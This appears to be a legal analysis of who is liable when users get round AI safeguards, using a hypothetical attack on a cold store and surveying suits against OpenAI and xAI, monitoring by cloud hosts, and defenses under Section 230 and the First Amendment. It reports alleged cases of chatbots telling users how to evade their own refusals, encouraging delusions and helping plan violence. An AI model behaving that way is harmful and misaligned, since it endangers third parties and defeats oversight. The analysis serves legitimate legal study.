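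Mosk's proposal would protect a developer that never looked for dangerous users and so never predicted anything. The majority's rule avoids that problem by also covering dangers a professional should have noticed, but AI monitoring has no long-established professional standard. A court could reasonably start with accounts that a developer had already flagged, because the owner would not have to prove what the developer should have noticed.

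### What reasonable care might require

If there is a duty, the owner must still show that the developer was careless. The parties are most likely to dispute the following measures.

| Measure | What might look careless | How the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Never testing whether users could get the model to attack industrial equipment, or ignoring a bad result | No test finds every weakness |
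| Monitoring | Having no automatic check for attacks on outside systems | The session looked like authorized security work |
| Acting on flagged accounts | Closing an alert unread | Reviewers dealt with more serious alerts first |
| Keeping out banned users | Letting a banned person sign up again with the same details | He returned through his employer's account |
| Verifying identity | Offering advanced hacking abilities to anyone with an email address | The employee had a real job at a real firm and would have passed |

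Testing a model before release is not enough. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of bringing out a model's abilities may become clear only after its release. A jury could therefore expect the developer of a hosted model to keep monitoring and repairing it for as long as customers can use it.

Clark's worry about false alarms also applies to monitoring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a developer's ten million users are planning an attack, and that its detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in every thousand honest users. The detector would then raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine, so reporting every alert to the police would be unreasonable.

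However, the developer could take a less burdensome step, such as pausing the session and asking the logistics firm whether it had authorized the work. This would also intrude less on privacy than calling the police, because the account belongs to the firm. The more serious and specific the threat, the more a jury could expect the developer to do.

It is harder for a developer to keep out a banned user who also has legitimate access through another account. If the developer had banned the employee's personal account for an earlier attempt on the cold store, it might not know that he was also one of the logistics firm's users. Its legal position would be worse if it required the names of all business users but never checked them against its list of bans.

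### Industry custom and the developer's own promises

Departing from industry custom counts against a developer, as it would against the logistics firm. Following custom helps a developer but does not guarantee a win, because a whole industry can be careless, as the World Trade Center's owner alleged of the fertilizer makers. Similarly, van der Merwe and colleagues write that breaking a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm is powerful and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, but complying with regulations does not usually prove that a company took enough care.

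A developer's published safety policy can also be evidence against it. Suppose the policy promises that staff will review alerts about attacks on infrastructure within a day, but this one waited three weeks. The owner could use the promise to show that the developer knew of the danger and considered a quick review practical. The legal standard would still be what a reasonable company would have done, and a court may give little or no weight to a policy that demands more. Treating every broken promise as negligence would also encourage developers to promise less. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks. Those developers therefore cannot avoid the problem by having no policy, but they can still write a vague one.

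### Clumsy and skilled circumvention

The employee's skill affects both whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness made any difference. If he used a method that had been public for months and required no expertise, the developer should have expected it and could probably have blocked it at modest cost. Someone with so little skill probably could not have shut down the plant without the model, so the owner would have a good case on both questions.

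If a user spent weeks inventing a new method, even a good safeguard might have failed, and it is easier to argue that he would have found another way in. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly when it rejected the claim that the fertilizer makers should have warned their dealers. Because the terrorists were so determined, the court would not presume that a warning would have stopped them.

The user's skill does not always help the developer, though. AISI found that the strongest safeguards take longer to defeat, and a longer attack gives the developer more chances to detect it. If one account made hundreds of failed attempts over several weeks, the record might show that the developer's monitoring was careless even though the model's refusals were good.

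### The owner's chances

In a state that follows the *Restatement*, a judge would probably find that the developer owed a duty and let a jury decide whether its safeguards and monitoring were reasonable. In New York, the owner would have to persuade the judge that a hosted model differs from bullets because the developer keeps control of it, and might well lose before trial. The owner's claim is more promising in California because of *Tarasoff*, particularly if someone at the developer had seen the threat and done nothing.

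The employee's motive does not affect the developer's duty, but it may affect the evidence. In version B, where he has a private grudge, he might tell the model whom he hates and what he wants to happen to them. The developer could then identify the intended victim, as Moore could from what Poddar told him. In version A, where he wants to win business for his firm, he might say nothing so revealing.

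The owner also has to find out who monitored the session. The logistics firm bought its access through a cloud host, so the host may have done the monitoring and the developer may never have seen the session. If so, the developer would be responsible only for its own testing, the safeguards it built into the model and any known weakness it failed to report to the host. The owner would have to bring any claim about the unread alert against the host.

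## What have courts done so far?

As of early December 2026, no court has heard the evidence and decided, in a reported judgment, whether an AI developer must pay for what a user did after getting round its safeguards. Dozens of pending suits raise that question or one close to it, most of them against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The reported rulings deal mainly with preliminary matters, such as which court should hear a case and whether the public may read the chat logs. The plaintiffs' allegations and OpenAI's account of its safeguards are therefore both untested.

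In some of these suits, the user got around a safeguard, while in others the plaintiffs allege that there were hardly any safeguards.

| Suit | Court | The safeguard at issue | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | San Francisco Superior Court | Refusals that a teenager allegedly got past | One judge is to handle it with similar suits |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | San Francisco Superior Court | A model that allegedly encouraged a killer's delusions | Grouped with *Raine* |
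| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (same killing) | Federal court, Northern District of California | As above | Judge let it continue, April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Federal court, Northern District of California | An account ban that the user evaded | Judge refused to seal the chat logs as a whole, December 2026 |
| Florida State University suit | Federal court in Florida | Alleged encouragement of a shooter | Widow answered the free-speech defense, October 2026 |
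| Anonymous stalking suit | San Francisco state court | A suspended account | Judge kept the account blocked, April 2026 |
| *St. Clair v. xAI* | New York, with a countersuit in Texas | An image tool with allegedly too few limits | Dispute over which court should hear it, early 2026 |
| Eight state attorneys general | A state court in each state | Allegedly false claims of safety | Filed October 2026 |

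### *Raine* and the misuse defense

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, the first suit of its kind against the company according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of its dangers. They allege that ChatGPT itself told Adam how to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. In October 2025 they also alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

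OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*. It cited risk factors that predated Adam's use of the chatbot and more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had directed him to seek help. It pleaded misuse and Section 230, a federal statute, as defenses. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safeguards and require minors to have a parent's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

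In California, a maker seldom defeats a claim entirely by proving misuse. Under the state's standard jury instruction, 1245, it must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. That will be hard, since circumvention is easy to foresee. Misuse that falls short of this standard can still reduce the damages, because California juries divide responsibility by percentages and parents recover less if their child was partly at fault. The cold store's owner never used the model, so it has no such fault to reduce its damages.

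The defense is even weaker if ChatGPT did suggest how to get around its own refusals. In *Robinson*, the New York molding-machine case, the employer decided to cut a hole in the safety gate, whereas the Raines allege that the product itself suggested the workaround.

The terms of use help OpenAI's defense less than its answer to the complaint might suggest, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and a user's breach of contract does not show that the product was safe. The terms are better evidence for the narrower point that OpenAI told users what the limits were.

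After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Whether a jury may hear about such a change depends on whether the case is in state or federal court. The Supreme Court of California held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that plaintiffs in strict liability cases may use a maker's later safety improvements as evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars that evidence unless the maker disputes that the improvement was feasible. Developers often patch their safeguards, so this difference could matter a good deal to plaintiffs choosing between the state and federal courts in San Francisco.

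On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 state suits, including *Raine* (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Coordination means one judge handles the evidence and legal questions the suits have in common. Murphy also put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Four more suits followed on October 14, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect those to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Late in the year, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

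### One killing, two estates

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams' estate, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's paranoid beliefs about his mother, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week before releasing the model he used. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the suit alongside *Raine*.

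Adams's position is closer to that of the cold store's owner than Adam Raine's is, because someone else's conversations with a model led to her death. The bank can't rely on any relationship between her and OpenAI, so it needs a duty that extends to strangers. Its main complaint is that the model went along with Soelberg when it should have resisted, rather than that he defeated a safeguard, so misuse is a weak defense for OpenAI. A better defense would be that a deliberate killing broke the chain of causation.

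Soelberg's own estate also sued, in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss that suit because the state court already had the Adams case. On April 13, 2026, he refused, rejecting the argument that the family was improperly shopping for a court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He saw "substantial doubt" that the mother's case would resolve the son's, as quoted on Law360's docket page, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Seeborg did not decide whether either estate has a good claim. His ruling means that a state judge and a federal judge may reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

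### Tumbler Ridge: a banned user who came back

The Tumbler Ridge suits come closest to the question of defeated safeguards, because nobody disputes that the user got around one. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

Eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's monitoring software picked out Van Rootselaar's account because her use of ChatGPT pointed to "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint filed on behalf of an injured 12-year-old and quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account. Its staff debated telling the police and decided against it. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

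Teachers, students and a principal filed further suits in California on September 2, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). That brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (CP24, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province also sued later that month, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). A private victim such as the cold store's owner can expect to have to go to court to see the logs, since even a government had to.

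The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI has answered with two kinds of motion.

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits so that the plaintiffs could bring them in British Columbia. It argued that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The witnesses and many of the records are in Canada, and American judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. But OpenAI itself made the decisions the plaintiffs complain of, which were to close an account and not to call the police.

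Moving the case to Canada would change how much it is worth. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and even after inflation the cap is modest by American standards. British Columbia's Apology Act also prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. That could matter because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police to the banned account. But OpenAI would lose possible defenses under Section 230 and the First Amendment, which are not part of Canadian law.

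The other motion challenges the claims themselves, and its unredacted text became public on December 7. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the news blog Bot Mutiny, reports OpenAI's argument that it has no duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That is the *Tarasoff* duty as California's legislature later narrowed it. The plaintiffs would have difficulty fitting their case to this duty because OpenAI was not treating Van Rootselaar, and a general threat of gun violence may not identify anyone. They can reply that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and considered calling the police, so the company did not have to predict danger without direct knowledge of what was said.

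OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT also gave her advice on avoiding its safeguards.

The 1,800 refusals are good evidence that ChatGPT's refusal training often worked, which helps OpenAI on the question of whether the model's design was defective. But the negligence claim is largely about other safeguards, namely the ban, the check on new accounts and the decision not to call the police, and there the refusals could show a jury how many chances the company had to notice her. Judging how well the training worked also requires the number of dangerous requests ChatGPT did not refuse, which OpenAI would have to supply.

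OpenAI's evidence on causation may help it more. The plaintiffs say updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that the user complained about the new version after a run of cautious answers and said she would switch to another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, the company can argue that ChatGPT mattered little by the time of the attack. That argument would not answer the claim that a call to the police in June 2025 might have prevented the shooting.

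Aiding and abetting is the harder claim to prove, because the defendant must have knowingly helped. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services. The companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Lawyers for Van Rootselaar's victims can point out that OpenAI, by contrast, had singled out her account and reviewed it. But OpenAI then banned her, which weakens the claim because it suggests the company did not mean to help her.

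OpenAI could argue that a person who signs up again after a ban is an intruder, not an "authorized user", because she no longer has valid permission, but this would not help it much. An intruder at a warehouse has to get past a lock, whereas anyone can open a ChatGPT account, and the dispute is about how hard OpenAI made it to come back. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the second account shared a phone number or payment card with the first.

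On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the logs. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found none of these reasons good enough. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions, including of guidance on weapons. The complete logs stay out of public view while the parties propose what else to withhold.

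Corley did not rule on whether OpenAI is liable. The order may still help other plaintiffs, because a company that cannot claim the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations has one less reason to withhold them. Corley also described ChatGPT's responses to a self-identified minor with mental health problems as "a central issue". OpenAI would rather argue about a duty to warn, where the precedents favor the company.

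### Suits that turn on what the developer knew

OpenAI had reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, but it says it could not have known what the gunman planned before the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow claims in a federal suit that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, also arguing that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

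The widow therefore needs a court to accept something like the broader half of *Tarasoff*, and must show that a reasonable developer would have detected the danger from the conversations. If the model actively helped plan the attack, however, the failure to warn would be irrelevant, and the claim would concern what OpenAI's own product contributed.

In a lawsuit reported in November 2026, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The plaintiff blames OpenAI, saying it put engagement ahead of safety.

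A San Francisco judge has ordered OpenAI to keep one user's ChatGPT account blocked and to give his chat logs to the lawyers of a woman suing the company, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman sued anonymously in April 2026, saying that the user, her former boyfriend, had just been released from a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, which it said was when it first learned of the situation.

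That order changed little for OpenAI, which had already blocked the account, and the judge did not rule on damages. But it let a named victim know about the danger and act on it, which the campus police never did for Tatiana Tarasoff. It also gives victims a way to put a developer on notice. A developer that receives a specific warning and then lets the person back in will find it hard to say later that it could not have known. The cold store's owner could use the same approach if it learned of the employee's grudge in time.

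### Grok's images

Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people around the start of 2026. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York that January. She alleges that users had Grok undress her in photographs, including one taken when she was 14, and that it kept producing such images after she objected. She argues that Grok is an unreasonably dangerous product. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

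In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in federal court in California over sexual images that a man allegedly made of them with an app built on its model. Their case involves a user, a business that built the app and the model's developer, which are almost all the roles in the cold-store case.

Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This position puts all the responsibility on the user and is most persuasive when the user worked hard to defeat a safeguard. St. Clair alleges that hardly any users had to make that effort. If competitors' services refuse such requests, she can cite them as examples of a safer design.

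xAI's Texas suit also shows the limits of relying on terms of service. St. Clair had an account, so xAI could argue that she had agreed to them. A person whose photograph somebody else uploads may have agreed to nothing, and neither did the cold store's owner.

### The states' claims about false assurances

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states' main charge is that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

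The states' deception claims cover OpenAI's safeguards. The states allege that some safeguards are easy to circumvent, that OpenAI tested new models too little before release, and that whistleblowers had warned of the dangers internally. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states' theory avoids much of what makes the private suits difficult. A state that sues over a misleading safety claim does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim, or that a stronger safeguard would have stopped a particular user. The user's wrongdoing hardly matters, because the alleged wrong is what OpenAI told its customers. A developer could defend itself if it had said plainly that people sometimes get past its safeguards. The theory therefore penalizes developers more for overstating their safeguards than for having weak ones, and a win for the states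 would not in itself compensate anyone for spoiled stock.

### Section 230

Two defenses could end many of these suits before trial. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but not the forum. Congress passed the law in 1996 after a New York judge treated an online service as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards.

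Section 230 protects a service only for content provided by someone else, which creates a difficulty for AI developers. A service loses protection for content that it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a flat-sharing site was not immune for discriminatory preferences it had required its users to state. A chatbot contributes much more to the content than that site did, because it composes the sentences.

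OpenAI could answer that the model only responds to what the user typed and draws on text that other people wrote. That argument is strongest when the user has circumvented safeguards, because the user supplies the purpose and presses for the result. But the model still writes the output, even if the user had to coax it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that AI-generated content may fall outside Section 230's protection, though the US Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on the statute. The statute's two sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, but courts are not bound by their view or by Gorsuch's remark.

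Judges have also limited the Section 230 defense based on what the plaintiff complains about. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged boys to drive recklessly, because the claim concerned Snap's design of its own product. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man sued after his former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app to send strangers to his home and workplace. He argued that the app lacked basic safety features, but the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because the harm came from what another user had posted.

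The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) is a particularly useful precedent for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. The owner of a website for models allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to assault, and warned nobody. The court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim for failure to warn, because a warning would not have required the company to remove or change anything its users had posted. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn, and OpenAI's main defense now is that it had no such duty.

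*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) is relevant to the states' suits. Yolo, which ran an anonymous messaging app, had promised to unmask and ban users who harassed others but allegedly did not. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim that the app's design was defective but allowed the claim that the company had misrepresented its safeguards. The eight state courts need not follow a federal court's reading of this federal statute, but the ruling suggests that a claim over a broken promise about a safeguard can survive when a challenge to the safeguard itself fails.

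OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 in *Raine*, but no court has issued a reported ruling on that defense in any of the chatbot suits described here. Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. The defense would be even weaker against the cold store's owner, because nobody published anything. The owner's complaint is that a model sent commands to a refrigeration plant.

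### The First Amendment

The other defense is free speech. An award of damages counts as government action, so the First Amendment can block a private lawsuit that would punish protected speech. A developer may argue that a chatbot's output is the developer's own speech, or that users have a right to receive it.

Courts have often protected publishers and artists from liability to avoid discouraging speech. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over a young listener's suicide. The court feared that artists would censor themselves if they could be held liable for how vulnerable people reacted to their work.

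Speech loses First Amendment protection when the speaker intends it to help a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which one killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer would not concede this, because it forbids criminal use and trains its model to refuse such requests. Its safeguards therefore help show that it lacked this intent, even when a user gets past them.

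The plaintiffs' better argument is that the publisher of a book or song releases the same words to everyone without learning who receives them, while a chatbot writes for one person, who may have just announced a plan to hurt somebody. A court that protected the song in *McCollum* could still find that tailored help with a crime is closer to conduct. The widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

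*Garcia* is the main ruling so far, and people have read too much into it. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She left the First Amendment argument undecided, but Bloomberg Government wrote that she had rejected it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

The free-speech defense should matter least when the model itself acts rather than gives advice. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but let the law regulate what the code does. Commands that switch off a cold store communicate almost nothing. If the employee had instead obtained written advice from the model and carried out the attack by hand, the developer would have a much more serious free-speech argument.

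### Cases nobody has brought

None of the suits described here involves an employee who bypassed a model's safeguards at work. The users were private individuals with their own accounts, so the plaintiffs had no employer to sue, and no judge has had to decide whether an employee who bypassed safeguards was acting within the scope of employment. Such suits may be missing because employers and their insurers tend to settle quietly, or because a business harmed by a rival's employee may not learn that AI was involved unless someone discloses the logs.

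Few court cases of any kind have involved the firm that deploys a model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$650 in damages for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer had asked an honest question, so the tribunal did not address liability when a user sets out to defeat the system.

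One developer has won a final judgment on whether it took enough care, though the user in that case had not defeated any safeguards. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that the output might be wrong and had not believed the claim, and the host had offered no evidence that OpenAI did less than a reasonable developer would. The judge refused to treat one error as proof of negligence. To avoid the same result, the cold store's owner would need an expert witness or a developer's own records to show what a careful company would have done.

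## What does the cloud host answer for?

If the cloud host monitored the employee's session, the cold store's owner may have a claim against it. The host's liability depends on how much of the service it ran. Large hosts offer AI models in three ways, often on the same platform.

### Renting, reselling and supervising

In the simplest case, a host rents out computers and the customer decides which model runs on them. Microsoft (2026) describes one such service, which provides dedicated capacity for open-source models or weights the customer trained elsewhere.

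A host can also sell access to another company's model. For some models on Microsoft's platform, such as those from Meta and Mistral, the developer sets the license terms and the price, while Microsoft runs the servers and processes the prompts and answers. Microsoft classifies the third-party models in its catalog as "Non-Microsoft Products" and accepts no responsibility or liability for them, even if the charge appears on its bill. Microsoft has not evaluated Anthropic's models or the open models it offers. Similarly, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names AI21 Labs, not Amazon, as the seller of AI21's models on Amazon's platform.

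In the third arrangement, the host both sells the model and supervises its use. Microsoft does this on its Azure cloud with "models sold by Azure", which include OpenAI's. Microsoft applies default filters and looks for patterns of abuse, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts or answers. If the logistics firm was using one of these models, Microsoft could have read an alert about the employee, but OpenAI could not.

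### Who monitors, and who can opt out

When Microsoft's software finds signs that a customer is repeatedly abusing a model Microsoft sells, it may select a sample of that customer's prompts and the model's answers for review. Other AI models do most of the reviewing, and Microsoft employees step in when necessary. Every customer can adjust how strict the filters are, but only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible program can ask Microsoft for permission to turn them off.

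The same customers can ask Microsoft to stop storing their prompts for people to review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can restrict an account if it finds severe or recurring abuse, but it warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. In an older version of the platform, customers can switch off the filter on certain models without approval, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*.

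Google's rules vary with the model and the customer's contract. The rules below are from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, as of November 2026.

| Model | What Google may keep | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary models | Prompts from suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | By default, customers with a master agreement instead of Google's online terms |
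| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment | By default, customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review |
| Other companies' "Advanced AI", such as Claude Mythos and GPT Astra | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Projects for which the developer approves an exemption, where it offers one |

Before using a model in the last row, customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which lets authorized staff read the stored material when necessary. For two of Anthropic's models, customers must also let Google share the data with Anthropic. On Google's platform, both Google and Anthropic might therefore have noticed the cold-store employee, and each could blame the other for not acting.

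These rules change quickly, so a victim would need the terms that applied on the day of the attack. In August 2026, Google Cloud still offered a form for requesting an exemption from logging on its ordinary models, but its November page no longer mentions the form.

The middle row would matter most to the cold store's owner. Judging by its name, the model in that row is more willing than others to help with hacking, yet a customer with a master agreement can use it without anyone at Google reading the logs. Google could answer that its automated analysis still runs, but a jury might question whether that is enough for a model that can break into a refrigeration plant.

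### Is the host a seller?

If a court accepts that a model is a product, strict liability extends beyond the developer to commercial sellers in the chain of distribution. The Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a car dealer in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964). It reasoned that the dealer might be the only company the victim could reach, and that a dealer can put pressure on the manufacturer to make safer cars. A large cloud host can put similar pressure on developers that need its customers.

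The rule hardly applies to a host that only rents out computers. Companies that rent out goods can also be strictly liable for defects in those goods, but the servers worked properly.

The closest precedents for a host that offers other companies' models come from Amazon's online store. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a woman was burned when a replacement laptop battery she had bought from another company on Amazon exploded. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package, regardless of who was named as the seller. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control, holding that only companies that had given up legal ownership of a product counted as its sellers.

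A host does more than Amazon did, because it runs the model each time a customer uses it. Under the California approach, naming AI21 as the seller might not protect Amazon. The Texas test is hard to apply to a hosted model because the customer never acquires title to the model. A host that advertises a model as "sold by Azure" would have more difficulty arguing in either state that it is not a seller.

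Many US states protect sellers that had no part in a product's design. The protection often ends if the seller altered the product or substantially controlled its design, or if the victim cannot collect from the manufacturer. A host that adds its own filters could therefore lose protection it would have kept by adding nothing. A host could also have to pay for harm caused by an open model if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The EU instead relies on rules for component makers.

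### When the host controls the safeguard

A negligence claim suits the supervising host better, because the owner can point to something the host did badly. The host may deny that it owed the owner any duty, but section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* offers a basis for one. It applies to a company that agrees to do a job for someone else and should realize that the job protects third parties. If the company does the job carelessly and a third party suffers physical harm, it can be liable if its carelessness increased the risk, if it had taken over a duty that the other party owed the victim, or if someone relied on it to do the job.

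Suppose a Microsoft reviewer had closed the alert about the cold store without reading it. In a state where developers owe a duty to people like the store's owner, the owner could argue that Microsoft took over that duty when it took over the monitoring. In New York, where the developer may owe no duty, the owner's better argument is that OpenAI had to rely on Microsoft to monitor the session because the prompts never reached OpenAI. Microsoft would reply that it monitors to enforce its own terms and never undertook to protect strangers.

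Under its terms, Google "may" log prompts and its staff "may" assess them, so a host with such terms breaks no promise by doing neither. The owner would instead have to show that a reasonable host would have acted. The terms also let Google's employees ask a customer to explain suspicious activity, so Google could have checked with the logistics firm.

A host could also be careless in approving an opt-out. A hospital has an obvious reason to keep outsiders from reading its prompts, and a host could reasonably agree. A delivery planner has much less reason, particularly if it wants a model with advanced hacking abilities. If Microsoft approved the planner's opt-out, its warning that detection may be less accurate without human review would help the owner show that Microsoft knew approval could weaken detection.

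A host that only rents out computers doesn't control any filters and may be unable to see the prompts, so it would usually win a lawsuit over the harm. The exception would be a host that had received a credible report about a particular customer and kept the service running, much like someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver.

### Is it enough to know that some customers do wrong?

The owner could also accuse the host of aiding and abetting the employee. Three recent US Supreme Court decisions make this difficult, although none concerns a claim under state tort law.

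In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Islamic State case, allegations that the companies had done little to keep the group off their platforms were not enough to make them liable, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) quotes the definition of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. Judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. But the assistance must relate to the wrong that injured the victim, and merely failing to stop customers seldom counts as assistance.

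The justices left open the possibility of liability for a supplier that provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or whose goods are especially dangerous. They cited *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The cold store's owner could compare a host to that wholesaler if the host had switched off monitoring for a customer that was plainly using a hacking model against strangers. The comparison is much weaker when the wrongdoer is one employee hiding among the logistics firm's legitimate users.

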